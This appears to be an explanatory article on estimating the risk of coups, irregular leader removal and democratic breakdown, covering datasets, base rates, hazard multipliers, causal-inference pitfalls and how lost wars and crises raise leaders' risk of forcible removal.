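# How wars, economic crises and technological shocks change the risk of coups and regime breakdown

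## What regime instability is and how its risk is measured

Regime instability refers to events in which a country's rulers lose power in violation of the rules, or in which one system of government replaces another. In most countries, neither happens in a given year. A lost war, a debt default, an epidemic or a revolution in a neighboring country can raise the odds, and political scientists have spent decades estimating by how much. When a country enters a crisis, judging how likely its government is to fall by force, or its democracy to end, requires knowing both the ordinary risk and the factor by which the crisis raises it.

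The way a ruler loses office also matters. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) followed national leaders who lost office between 1919 and 2003 for a year afterward. About 8% of those who left by the rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left against the rules. A ruler who fears a forced exit therefore has more reason to gamble than one facing an ordinary election.

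### The outcomes

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only overt attempts and leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Civilians can also lead attempts. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led one in 1962 and failed because too little of the army backed him. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded Niger's presidential guard, succeeded in July 2023 when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum.

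An irregular removal is any loss of office against the country's rules, whether by coup, revolt, assassination or foreign force. The standard example of an irregular removal without a coup is that of Idi Amin of Uganda, whom Tanzania's army drove out in 1979. Powell and Thyne exclude the case from their count of coups because foreigners were the main actors.

Democratic breakdown is the replacement of a democracy by an autocracy, as in Chile in 1973, when General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended an elected government. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, separates breakdowns by coup, civil war or invasion from those in which the elected incumbent ends democracy, usually by abolishing or rigging elections. Powell and Thyne do not count a leader's seizure of extra powers as a coup, because nobody is trying to unseat the executive.

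Executive aggrandizement is slower. An executive already in office removes the limits on power one at a time. John Joseph Chin, who maintains a dataset of coups, described in *Modern Ghana* how constraints on Benin's President Patrice Talon weakened after his election in 2016. Opposition candidates could not compete in the 2019 parliamentary election, which took place amid repression of mass protests and an internet shutdown, and two major datasets classed the country as an autocracy as a result. Aggrandizement does not always lead to autocracy, and it can stop or partly reverse, as it did in Benin from 2022. Autocratization is a broader term for any substantial decline in a regime's democratic qualities, whether or not it ends in breakdown.

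Autocratic breakdown is the end of an autocratic regime, whatever replaces it. The Taliban government in Afghanistan is a clear example. It fell in November 2001 after the American attack, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) lists it among the regimes ousted by foreign forces. A dictator's death or replacement does not by itself count as breakdown, because the ruling group often survives its leader.

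One event can fall under several of these headings. The 1973 overthrow of Chile's government was a coup, an irregular removal and a democratic breakdown. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger tried to overthrow Tchiani's junta (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). If they had succeeded, it would have been a coup and an irregular removal but not a democratic breakdown, because Niger was no longer a democracy.

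The same shock can also make one outcome more likely and another less likely. In 1978 Amin faced a mutiny in his army and sent troops into Tanzania after the rebels. Goemans interprets the invasion as a way to deal with the threat from his soldiers. Whether or not it lowered the risk of a coup, it brought in the foreign army that removed him. An emergency decree that lets a president arrest officers and close newspapers could likewise make a coup harder and aggrandizement easier. Aggrandizement can also provoke a coup, as it did in Panama in 1951, when a coup ousted the president after he dissolved parliament and suspended the supreme court's judges.

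Goemans found the same thing statistically. Leaders who had held office before were less likely to lose it by the rules and more likely to lose it irregularly. Higher income per head reduced the risk of irregular removal, but the effect disappeared when he pooled all kinds of exit. An analyst who looks only at overall "stability" can find that a crisis has no effect when it has large, opposite effects on regular and irregular removal.

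### What the datasets count

Archigos lists leaders, how each one entered and left office, and what happened to them afterwards. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) covered 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and version 4.1, on the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page, runs to the end of 2015. The list is particularly useful for autocracies, where an irregular change of leader can signal political change that does not show up in a democracy score.

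Powell and Thyne's dataset lists successful and failed coup attempts. They merged 14 earlier lists and checked 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and other records. They threw out nearly two-thirds, including 171 they could find no trace of, 167 that involved no overt move to seize power, and 153 that were rebel fighting. With seven cases they added, the dataset contains 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded.

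*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which also covers coups since the Second World War. Colpus adds information on who the plotters were, what they wanted and their relationship to the ruling group, so researchers can distinguish a coup that replaces one general with another from a coup that ends a regime.

The dataset by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz lists autocratic regimes and records when each began, when it ended and how it ended. It defines a regime as a ruling group and the rules it uses to pick leaders, so one regime can last through several leaders.

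V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, measures democratic quality. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts rate countries on over 600 attributes, and researchers at the University of Gothenburg combine the ratings into indices from 0 to 1. They also sort countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. By this measure, a democracy breaks down when it moves from either type of democracy to either type of autocracy.

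The number of coups depends heavily on the definition used. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Powell and Thyne's list has 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and leaders who seize extra power. The Cline Center's list covers about six more years, which cannot explain a gap that wide. Comparing a crisis rate from one list with a baseline from the other will therefore produce a multiplier that partly reflects the difference in definitions.

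### How often these events happen

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group of cases. The widest group is all countries in all years, with or without a crisis, and its rate is called the unconditional rate.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) lists more than 490 coup attempts since 1950. Subtracting the 457 up to the end of 2010 leaves at least 33 in the fifteen and a half years to July 2026, or about two a year. Across the 179 countries that V-Dem currently classifies, that is roughly 1.2% per country per year. The same subtraction for successful coups gives 18 in fourteen years, or about 0.7%. Both figures are rough because they depend on the earlier counts being unchanged, and Powell announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming. They are still clearly below the rate from 1950 to 2010, when there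 were about seven and a half attempts a year among fewer countries.

The best available rate for irregular removals covers 1919 to 2003, when Goemans counts 478 in 10,938 leader-years, or 4.4% a year. Elsewhere in the same paper he gives 477 removals by domestic forces and 43 by foreign ones, which would make the rate 4.8%. The lower total fits his other figures better. Of his 2,130 leaders, 1,319 left by regular means and 177 through ill health, so 478 irregular removals would leave 156 still in office at the end, about what one would expect from 164 countries. Today's rate is almost certainly lower, because coups accounted for many of these removals and have become rarer. It can hardly be below 0.7%, the rate for successful coups alone.

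*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies has fallen by eight since its peak of 95 in 2016, a net loss of about 1% a year. Because new democracies offset some of the breakdowns, the breakdown rate is at least 1% a year. Thirteen of the 87 might be autocracies and eight of the autocracies might be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

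Treisman disputes the alarm that such figures usually cause, because recent breakdown rates were not historically unusual on most of the measures he compared. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) repeats this argument and attributes most of the backsliding to low incomes and young institutions. The share of countries that V-Dem rates as democratic has fallen further since his data end, from 52% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. He also finds that coups account for 44% of past democratic breakdowns and incumbents for 49% on the long-running Polity ratings. On the ratings of the American organisation Freedom House, which begin in 1972, the shares are 23% and 76%. Coups have become much less common, without a matching rise in takeovers by incumbents.

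### Hazard, multiplier and absolute risk

The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the annual hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one event over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. With a hazard of 1% a year, a country has a 99% chance of avoiding an event each year and a 0.99^10, or 90.4%, chance of avoiding one for ten years. The ten-year risk is 9.6%, slightly less than ten times 1%, because the first event can happen in a later year only if none happened earlier.

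The multiplier is the hazard under some condition divided by the hazard without it. Over three years, a 1% annual hazard gives a risk of 3.0%. A crisis that multiplies the hazard by five throughout that period raises the risk to 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3%. A government or an investor should care about the absolute difference, which is 11.3 percentage points here.

| Hazard without the crisis, per year | Multiplier | Hazard in the crisis, per year | Three-year risk without the crisis | Three-year risk in the crisis | Added risk, in points |
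|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033% | 10 | 0.33% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 5% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 11.3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 14.3% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

A tenfold multiplier adds less than one percentage point to the tiny base in the top row, while a multiplier of one and a half adds nearly seven to the large base in the bottom row. The tiny base is realistic. Good Authority reported that Treisman used income, growth, political history and the politics of neighbouring countries to estimate the yearly chance of democratic breakdown in the United States in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000. His figure was 78 times higher for Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972, or under 2.6% and under 6.8%. Both democracies fell the following year. Two cases cannot refute a probability, but such a low figure for Germany in 1932 suggests that the model missed much of what contemporaries could see.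 The American estimate is also dated, since Nord and colleagues took the United States off their list of liberal democracies for 2025, citing a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, though they still class it as an electoral democracy.

Two mistakes are common with multipliers. The first is to apply them to the unconditional rate, which already includes the crisis years. Suppose the hazard is 1% in quiet years and 5% in crisis years, and one year in ten is a crisis year. The unconditional rate is then 1.4%, and multiplying it by five gives 7% instead of the correct 5%. The second is to treat an odds ratio, which many statistical models produce, as a multiplier. The two are nearly equal for rare events, but on a base of 5%, an odds ratio of five raises the hazard to 20.8%, while a multiplier of five raises it to 25%.

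### The order of work

A risk estimate has to start by defining the outcome, because the baseline risk, the multiplier for a shock and even whether the shock raises or lowers the risk depend on it. For example, someone worried about instability in Benin in early 2025 could have meant a coup, which soldiers attempted that December, or further democratic erosion under an elected president.

The next step is to estimate a baseline rate from a reference class of similar countries. Chin counts 17 coup attempts in Africa from 2020 to December 2025. Over 54 countries and six years, that is about 5% per country per year, four times the world rate. A narrower class would be more like the country in question but would leave fewer events to count. Even with 17 attempts, the true rate could be between about 3% and 8% because of chance alone.

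The multiplier should come from studies that compare the same outcome in similar countries with and without the shock. No such studies exist for an unprecedented shock, such as a fast transition to advanced AI, so its multiplier has to be estimated from the shocks that most resemble it. In both cases the multiplier may not be causal, because a government already close to falling may bring on the crisis itself, as Amin did when he went to war with Tanzania. This problem is called endogeneity.

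The ten-year risk depends heavily on how long a crisis's effect lasts. If a crisis multiplies the 1% country's annual hazard by five for three years, its ten-year risk rises from 9.6% to 20.1%. If the effect lasts the whole decade, the risk rises to 40.1%.

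## How to separate the effect of a crisis from its causes

Dividing the coup rate in crisis years by the rate in calm years measures the effect of the crisis only if the two groups of years are alike in every other way that affects coup risk. They seldom are, and the differences can make the ratio too high or too low.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

Instability can cause the slump that appears to have caused it, a problem known as reverse causation. *National Defense, Economic Growth and the Role of Political Institutions* (Blum 2020) reports a study by Blum and Klaus Gründler of 180 countries from 1950 to 2017. Income per head grew by 2.3% in years without a coup attempt and shrank by 0.4% in years with one. Their estimates suggest that coup attempts cause most of this 2.7-point gap, which could otherwise be taken as evidence that slumps cause coups. After allowing for lasting differences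 between countries and for good and bad years worldwide, they estimate that a coup attempt cuts growth by 2.2 points. A second model, which allows for the path of income over the previous four years, puts the loss at 3.0%.

An obvious way to exclude economic damage caused by the coup itself is to look at growth in the year before it. Aya and Tucker (2026), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility*, found that growth averaged 2.7% in that year, against 4.0% in the same countries' ordinary years. But political trouble can also start before a coup, so an early slump may be a symptom of the instability that ends in one. Arezki and Fetzer (2019) found higher political turnover in the months before coup attempts. Kent and Phan (2014), in *Business Cycles with Revolutions*, found that a higher estimated chance of mass unrest affects output and investment even when no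 unrest breaks out.

Selection is a different problem, in which the regimes already most at risk are more likely to enter a crisis. Rulers start many of the wars they fight. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders who fear forcible removal are more likely to start conflicts. These leaders have less to lose by gambling on war, because forcible removal usually leads to exile, prison or death.

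A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 leaders are insecure and have a 20% chance of forcible removal in the next year, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. Thirty of the insecure leaders and 45 of the secure ones start wars, and war changes nobody's risk. About 9.2% of the leaders at war will lose office by force, compared with 3.4% of the rest, so the raw multiplier is 2.7 even though the true one is 1. If war did protect some of these leaders, the raw comparison could also hide that.

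Selection also affects research on what coups do to growth, because the weak institutions and social conflict that make coups more likely also hold back development. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson, 2016) therefore compares successful coups with failed ones, since countries in both groups had enough risk to produce an attempt. Chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In Chile in 1973, the plotters reportedly kept a loyal admiral out of the way by cutting his phone lines and sabotaging his car. In the more democratic countries, a successful coup lowered growth in income per head by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade. In autocracies the estimates were smaller, imprecise and sometimes positive. The design assumes that successful and failed coups don't differ in other ways that affect growth, and it measures only the effect of a coup succeeding rather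 than failing. Failed coups may also do harm, since Aya and Tucker found losses after both kinds and no statistically significant difference between them.

Sometimes an unmeasured third factor drives both the shock and the outcome. Matta and colleagues (2021) found that output fell more in political crises with mass protest than in those without, where there was usually no significant fall. They could not tell whether protest caused the larger fall or was only a sign of a worse crisis. Large measured differences between countries can also suggest unmeasured ones. In Aya and Tucker's data, life expectancy was 56 years in the cases with a coup and 67 in the others, and countries with coups had experienced about five times as many coups in the previous decade. Aya and Tucker gave more weight to the cases without a coup that resembled those with one, until the two groups nearly matched, and still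 found a loss of 2.3 points. That method cannot match countries on something nobody recorded, such as the loyalty of a presidential guard.

Errors in GDP data can also distort estimates of a slump's effect. Blum and Gründler (2020) used satellite images of lights at night instead of regional output figures, which they considered too unreliable, especially in developing countries. Aya and Tucker point out that growth figures are particularly volatile in poor and fragile states, where coups are most common. Random errors in recording slumps usually pull the estimated multiplier towards one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 country-years are real slumps with a coup hazard of 6%, and the other 800 have a hazard of 2%. If the statistics miss 50 of the slumps and wrongly record 50 normal years as slumps, the hazards appear to be 5% and 2.25%, and the multiplier falls from 3 to 2.2. Errors that are not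 random can bias it in either direction, for instance when a government in trouble inflates its growth figures.

Controlling for a variable can bias the estimate of a crisis's effect if the crisis itself changed that variable. For example, foreign governments often impose sanctions because of a coup. Aya and Tucker found new sanctions in 19% of the country-years with a coup and 6% of the others. Growth was 1.4 points lower in the year of a coup without financial sanctions and 4.3 points lower when a coup came with them. The smaller figure leaves out the effect of sanctions, which many coups bring on, so it understates the full effect of a coup. A study of recessions and coups makes the same mistake if it controls for strikes, because a recession may cause strikes that lead to a coup.

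Finally, coups are so rare that a handful of cases can decide the result. Fewer than one in twenty country-years in Blum's sample contain an attempt. If an analyst finds 4 coups in 50 crisis years and 20 in 1,000 calm years, coups appear four times as likely in crisis years. But with so few cases, the true risk in a crisis year could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, or roughly 1 to 10 times the risk in a calm year. Switching from yearly to monthly data gives twelve times as many rows but no additional coups.

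### Four designs and what they assume

A hazard model with controls estimates how the hazard varies with the crisis and with other measured conditions. One common form is

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* × crisis + *c* × controls + *f*(*t*)

where *h* is the hazard and *t* is the time since the last event. The number *e*^*b* is an odds ratio. Kent and Phan used a similar model to estimate the chance that mass unrest begins, given the previous year's economic growth and how democratic the country was. They counted only the start of each campaign, because campaigns lasted almost six years on average and each further year is not a new outbreak. Downturns went with more unrest, and regimes between full autocracy and full democracy faced the greatest risk. Measuring conditions a year earlier removes some reverse causation, and the controls deal with common causes that somebody has measured. The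 result is causal only if no unmeasured factor drives both the crisis and the event.

Fixed effects account for unmeasured factors that stay constant within a country. They give each country its own baseline, so the model compares a country's crisis years with its own calm years. The two countries in this invented table have unrealistically long records so that the rates are round numbers.

| | Calm years | Coups in calm years | Crisis years | Coups in crisis years | Multiplier |
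|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable country | 800 | 8 (1%) | 100 | 2 (2%) | 2 |
| Fragile country | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 2 |
| Both together | 900 | 18 (2%) | 200 | 22 (11%) | 5.5 |

In an example with two countries, one fragile and one stable, a crisis doubles the hazard in each, but the combined data give a multiplier of 5.5. The fragile country has half of all the crisis years and only a ninth of the calm ones, so this figure mixes the effect of a crisis with the effect of being fragile. A model of proportional changes with country fixed effects gives the correct multiplier of 2. A linear model, which estimates added percentage points, would give 9 points without fixed effects and about 4 with them.

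Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, found a similar change in real data. A past coup was one of the strongest predictors of another when they allowed only for differences between regions. When they gave each country its own baseline, using country fixed effects, this link disappeared. Part of the reason is that a country can go from "no past coup" to "past coup" only once, which leaves little variation to study. Fixed effects also account only for causes of fragility that stay constant, not for hidden causes that change over time, such as a growing split in the army. Nor do they establish whether the slump or the instability came first.

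An instrumental variable is a source of outside variation that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Rainfall is often used as an instrument for economic shocks, although its validity is disputed. Blum and Gründler used coups elsewhere in a region as an instrument for coups at home, and the estimated loss of growth was similar to their main result. The estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the cause. For example, with invented figures, if a coup nearby raises a country's own coup risk by 5 percentage points and lowers its average growth by 0.1 points, the estimated loss of growth from a coup at home is 0.1 / 0.05, or 2 points.

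The method can deal with reverse causation, hidden causes and random measurement error together, but it relies on the demanding assumption that a nearby coup affects a country's growth only by changing the risk of a coup at home. If the nearby coup also costs the country 0.04 points of growth through lost trade, the true cost of a coup at home is only 0.06 / 0.05, or 1.2 points. Even a small effect through trade causes a large error because it is divided by a small number. Blum and Gründler controlled for trade and for conflict between states. They also cite research that found no causal spread of coups between countries, which is awkward for their design. If coups cluster in a region without causing one another, some shared condition probably explains the cluster, and it could well depress growth too.

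A difference-in-differences design compares the change in countries hit by a shock with the change over the same period in countries that were not. This removes fixed differences between countries and shocks common to all of them. Blum and Gründler's estimate of 2.2 points comes from a model of this kind. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the affected countries would have followed the same trend as the others without the shock. Aya and Tucker's averages show why this assumption matters. Growth in the year of a coup was just over 1%, which is nearly 3 points below the ordinary rate of 4.0% but less than 2 points below the rate in the year before the coup. If growth was already falling, part of the drop might have happened without the coup.

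An event study estimates the effect separately for each year before and after a shock, so it can reveal a decline that began before the shock. Blum and Gründler's event study covers four years before a coup and three after. They find that the slowdown in growth lasts two years at most, and that growth does not speed up later to make up for it. Aya and Tucker find that a country has lost about five percentage points of cumulative growth five years after a coup, although this figure includes the damage from any further coups within those years. Both studies imply a lasting loss of income, but the evidence that coups harm growth is stronger than the evidence for how much.

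### Which causes of coups survive

Researchers can choose among dozens of control variables, which makes it easy to find a model that supports a favourite theory. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 earlier studies and found that even the most common variable, income per head, appeared in fewer than 80% of them. They therefore applied extreme bounds analysis to monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. This method estimates a relationship repeatedly with different sets of controls to see whether it holds up.

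Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 candidate causes of coups in more than three million models. Every model included seven variables that had each appeared in at least a dozen earlier studies: income, growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before, and three terms for the time since the last one. They combined each of the other 59 variables with every possible set of up to three of the rest. The original version of the test rejects a variable if even one model gives an estimate of the opposite sign, so almost every variable fails when there are enough models. Gassebner and colleagues instead required more than 90% of the distribution of estimates to lie on one side of zero, and also reported which variables passed at 95%.

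Only 8 of the 59 additional variables passed at the 90% level when the models allowed for regional differences. Government crises, purges, general strikes and state repression were associated with more coups, while perceived political stability, secure property rights, democratic neighbours and, unexpectedly, faster population growth were associated with fewer. Of these, only government crises passed at 95%. With country fixed effects, which ruled out variables that never change, 11 of 51 passed, including civil war and a small population. Income, democracy and measures of the military, such as its budget or its division into rival forces, passed in neither version, but a factor that fails such a hard test may still matter.

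Slow growth in the previous year was still linked to higher coup risk, scoring 96% in the regional models and 93% with country fixed effects. Blum notes that growth fails the 95% threshold in this study, but that is true only with country fixed effects. The result weakens his assumption that economic conditions do not affect the timing of coups. The link is modest, however. In the average estimate from the regional models, growth five points lower goes with a yearly coup risk about 0.9 percentage points higher.

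### Forecasting and carrying a multiplier over

Gassebner and colleagues say that their method shows correlation, not causation. Correlation is enough for forecasting, which needs only a stable relationship. Arezki and Fetzer's finding is useful for this reason, since a jump in turnover could warn of a coup even if reshuffles have never caused one. Government crises are also a good predictor, because a government in crisis is often already close to falling. A real cause can also be a poor predictor. Kent and Phan found a clear link between downturns and unrest, but their model explained very little of when unrest began, because sudden events such as a protester's suicide often set it off.

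Applying a multiplier to a new kind of shock requires knowing why the old kind raised the risk. Gassebner and colleagues describe a plotter who acts if

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is worth more than the status quo, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the gain from winning and *C* is the (negative) payoff from failing. A recession might raise *p* by persuading plotters that the public would accept them. It might also make the status quo worse for officers and officials, because the government has less money to keep them loyal. A new technology that filled the treasury while putting many people out of work could raise *p* and improve the status quo for the elite at the same time. A multiplier from past recessions cannot show which effect would be larger. A forecaster who knew only the correlation might even predict a lower risk, because growth would be high.

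An average can combine opposite effects, even within one kind of event. *Are regime changes always bad economics*, a study of daily stock-market returns, found that prices fell by about 2% after coups overall but rose by about 10% after pro-business coups. They also rose by 4% after leaders resigned. Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what happens to everyone else, but these differences are a reason to check which cases an average includes before using it.

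### Checklist for a published multiplier

- Did the researchers measure the crisis before the event, and could trouble that was already under way have caused both?
- Could the leader or the plotters have chosen the crisis or its timing?
- Does the study compare each country with itself, and what else changed in those countries at the same time?
- Did the crisis produce any of the controls?
- How many events happened in the crisis years? If there are fewer than about ten, look at the range of estimates before the average.
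- Is the number a ratio of hazards, an odds ratio or a change in percentage points?
- Does the result hold up with other reasonable controls and another dataset?
- If the multiplier is for a different kind of shock, does that shock work through the same mechanism?

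## Estimating the risk to leaders during and after wars

A leader who has just lost a war runs a far higher risk of forcible removal than one who is still fighting. A war against another state may lower the risk of a coup while it lasts, but coups become more likely during civil wars. A single multiplier for "war" would average these effects, so an estimate has to specify the kind of war and whether it is over.

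### The year after a lost war

In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans tracked what happened to national leaders after wars and international crises (confrontations between states that stop short of war) from 1919 to 2003. Their data include 49 leaders in the year after a lost war, 24 of whom had left office by the end of that year. Of those 24, two died naturally, three left unharmed, twelve went into exile and seven went to prison. So 19 of the 49 (38.8%) suffered punishment, meaning exile, prison or violent death.

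Leaders met the same fates in 427 of 9,824 leader-years without conflict, or 4.3%, so the raw multiplier is about nine. At the 4.3% rate, we would expect about two punishments among 49 leaders. This is the right rate to multiply because it excludes years of conflict.

The risk estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 49 cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 53%, or 6 to 12 times the ordinary risk.

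The danger passes quickly. Only one of the 25 leaders in the second year after a lost war was punished, which is close to the ordinary rate, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 20%. The table gives the number of leaders punished in each year after a war or crisis.

| Outcome | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War lost | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | 2 of 14 (14.3%) |
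| War drawn | 0 of 55 (0%) | 4 of 49 (8.2%) | 2 of 37 (5.4%) | 1 of 29 (3.4%) |
| War won | 3 of 45 (6.7%) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 41 (0%) | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| Crisis lost | 13 of 127 (10.2%) | 14 of 109 (12.8%) | 8 of 80 (10.0%) | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Crisis drawn | 4 of 189 (2.1%) | 9 of 171 (5.3%) | 5 of 129 (3.9%) | 3 of 108 (2.8%) |
| Crisis won | 4 of 152 (2.6%) | 6 of 138 (4.3%) | 3 of 109 (2.8%) | 3 of 90 (3.3%) |

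The rows do not cover exactly the same leaders. For example, 40 of the 45 leaders in the first year after a victory were still in power at the end of that year, but the second year includes 47 leaders.

Winning a war did not visibly reduce a leader's risk of punishment. Three of 45 victors were punished, which is slightly above the ordinary rate but statistically indistinguishable from it. The absence of punishments among the 55 leaders who fought to a draw is only weak evidence of protection, because a group that size at ordinary risk would have none about 9% of the time. Over all four years, leaders who fought to a draw had an average yearly risk of 4.1%, almost the same as leaders in peacetime.

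Losing a crisis multiplies a leader's risk by about 2.4 in the first year, less than losing a war does, but the effect lasts longer. The risk was still 10% in the third year. This may be because a lost war removes the most vulnerable leaders almost at once, while a lost crisis leaves them in office and still at risk. Applying the ninefold multiplier for several years after a lost war would greatly overstate the risk, while dropping the crisis multiplier after one year would understate it.

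Before a war ends, an estimate of the leader's risk has to average over the possible outcomes. Defeat, draw and victory were about equally common in these data, and 22 of the 149 leaders (14.8%) were punished in the following year, 3.4 times the ordinary rate. If a country has a 60% chance of losing, and a win or a draw leaves its leader at the ordinary risk, the leader's risk is 0.6 × 38.8% + 0.4 × 4.3%, or 25%.

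### Why defeat has this effect

Goemans explains the pattern by how defeat changes plotters' motives and the support they expect. Defeat often leads to a reorganisation of the army, which threatens the careers of officers who performed poorly and gives them a reason to stage a coup. The victor may also demand limits on the defeated army, and officers may want to seize power to block or overturn the peace treaty. The public takes defeat as a sign that the leader is incompetent, which makes it easier for plotters to justify a coup to their troops and to believe that others will join them.

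Victory reverses most of these incentives. A successful army is well placed to argue for its budget, and a popular general can enter politics by legal means. But voters with other concerns can still remove a victorious leader. Winston Churchill lost an election after victory in Europe in 1945, and George H. W. Bush lost one after the Gulf War of 1991.

Goemans therefore expected defeated leaders to lose office by force or not at all. The 49 cases fit this well, since only three leaders left office alive and unharmed in the first year.

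### What the multiplier of nine includes

The 38.8% measures what happened to leaders, not how they left office, so it is not a rate of coups or even of irregular removals. Some leaders leave by the rules and still go to prison. Applying the shares that Goemans reports to his totals implies that roughly a fifth of all punished leaders had left office regularly.

The count also includes leaders whom the victor removed, as Tanzania's army removed Idi Amin. Such cases are not evidence that defeat turns an army against its own leader. Goemans counts 43 removals by foreign forces, enough to account for all 19 punishments, so the totals cannot show how many were domestic. If the victor were responsible for nine, the domestic risk would be 10 in 49, or 20%, and the multiplier would be less than five. The full figure is the right one for estimating whether a defeated leader will survive, but estimating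 whether his own army will overthrow him requires the lower domestic figure, which is known much less precisely.

Selection probably inflates the number too, because insecure leaders are more likely to start wars, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If defeat had no effect, the 49 leaders would need to have had a yearly risk of nearly 40% before they lost, nine times that of other leaders. The drop to one in 25 in the second year also suggests a sudden shock, although the least secure leaders would lose power first even without one.

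Chiozza and Goemans address selection with a competing-risks model, which estimates separate hazards for different ways of leaving office. Each hazard has the form

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *α* × *e*^(*βx*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the ordinary hazard after *t* years in office, *α* is a factor for the leader's country, and *x* records circumstances such as a lost war. The country factor averages one and allows some countries to be persistently more dangerous for their leaders than others. For forcible removal its estimated variance is 0.77, so a country one standard deviation above average has almost twice the usual hazard. Like fixed effects, the factor cannot capture something that changed shortly before the war.

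The table converts their estimates into multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Circumstance | Forcible removal | Regular removal |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a war | 18 (10–35) | 0.7 (0.3–1.7) |
| Lost a crisis | 3.8 (2.1–6.9) | 0.6 (0.3–1.0) |
| Drew a war | 0.5 (0.1–2.0) | 0.7 (0.3–1.8) |
| Won a war | 0.7 (0.2–3.3) | 0.4 (0.1–1.0) |
| Started the conflict | 0.3 (0.2–0.6) | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |
| Was the target | 1.4 (0.9–2.3) | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) |

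Defeat in war multiplies the hazard of forcible removal by about 18 and has no clear effect on regular removal. The raw multiplier is only nine, partly because it compares the shares of leaders who fall within a year, and those shares rise more slowly than the hazard, which is a rate at each moment. Converting both yearly shares into constant hazards raises the raw multiplier to about eleven. The rest of the difference comes from the model's adjustments and from its focus on how leaders left office instead of their later fate. For a yearly probability, the observed 38.8% is a better starting point than 18 times the 4.3% baseline, which would give almost 80%, about twice the observed risk.

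The model also assumes that an effect is the same for new and long-serving leaders. Chiozza and Goemans tested this and found no sign that the effect of defeat changes with time in office. How long the effect lasts after the war is a separate question, and the yearly counts are more informative about it.

### Do dictators pay more for defeat than democrats?

Most research suggests that losing a war hurts democratic leaders less than non-democratic ones, even though voters can remove them. Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found that the outcome of a war had little effect on how long democratic leaders stayed in office. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argued that the survival of non-democratic leaders depends more on how a war ends. A defeated dictator also has more to fear from losing office, because he is less likely than a democratic leader to retire safely.

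The book's results for forcible removal alone complicate this. Chiozza and Goemans estimated the effect of defeat separately for each type of regime and found that it raised the hazard in all of them. Defeat multiplied the hazard by an estimated 39 in autocracies, 12 in regimes between autocracy and democracy, 43 in parliamentary democracies and 17 in presidential ones. The differences between these estimates mean little because the estimates are so imprecise. The interval for autocracies runs from 13 to 119, and the one for parliamentary democracies from 3 to more than 500.

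So few elected leaders lose office by force that the usual method of estimating risk can fail. If none of the leaders with some characteristic are forcibly removed, or all of them are, the estimated risk multiplier for that characteristic heads towards zero or infinity. In Chiozza and Goemans's data, for instance, no leader who won a war while the economy was growing was forcibly removed. They cite another researcher's hazard model in which a nearly empty category produced an estimate on the order of 71,000. They handled such cases with a method that pulls extreme estimates back towards no effect, which makes the results usable but not precise.

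Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between relative and absolute risk. Suppose the prime minister of a stable parliamentary democracy has a 0.1% yearly risk of forcible removal. Multiplying that by 43 gives about 4%, the ordinary risk for leaders worldwide. The same multiplier would make removal almost certain for most autocrats. Defeat can therefore greatly raise democratic leaders' relative risk of forcible removal but add little to the number who lose office, most of whom lose elections for other reasons.

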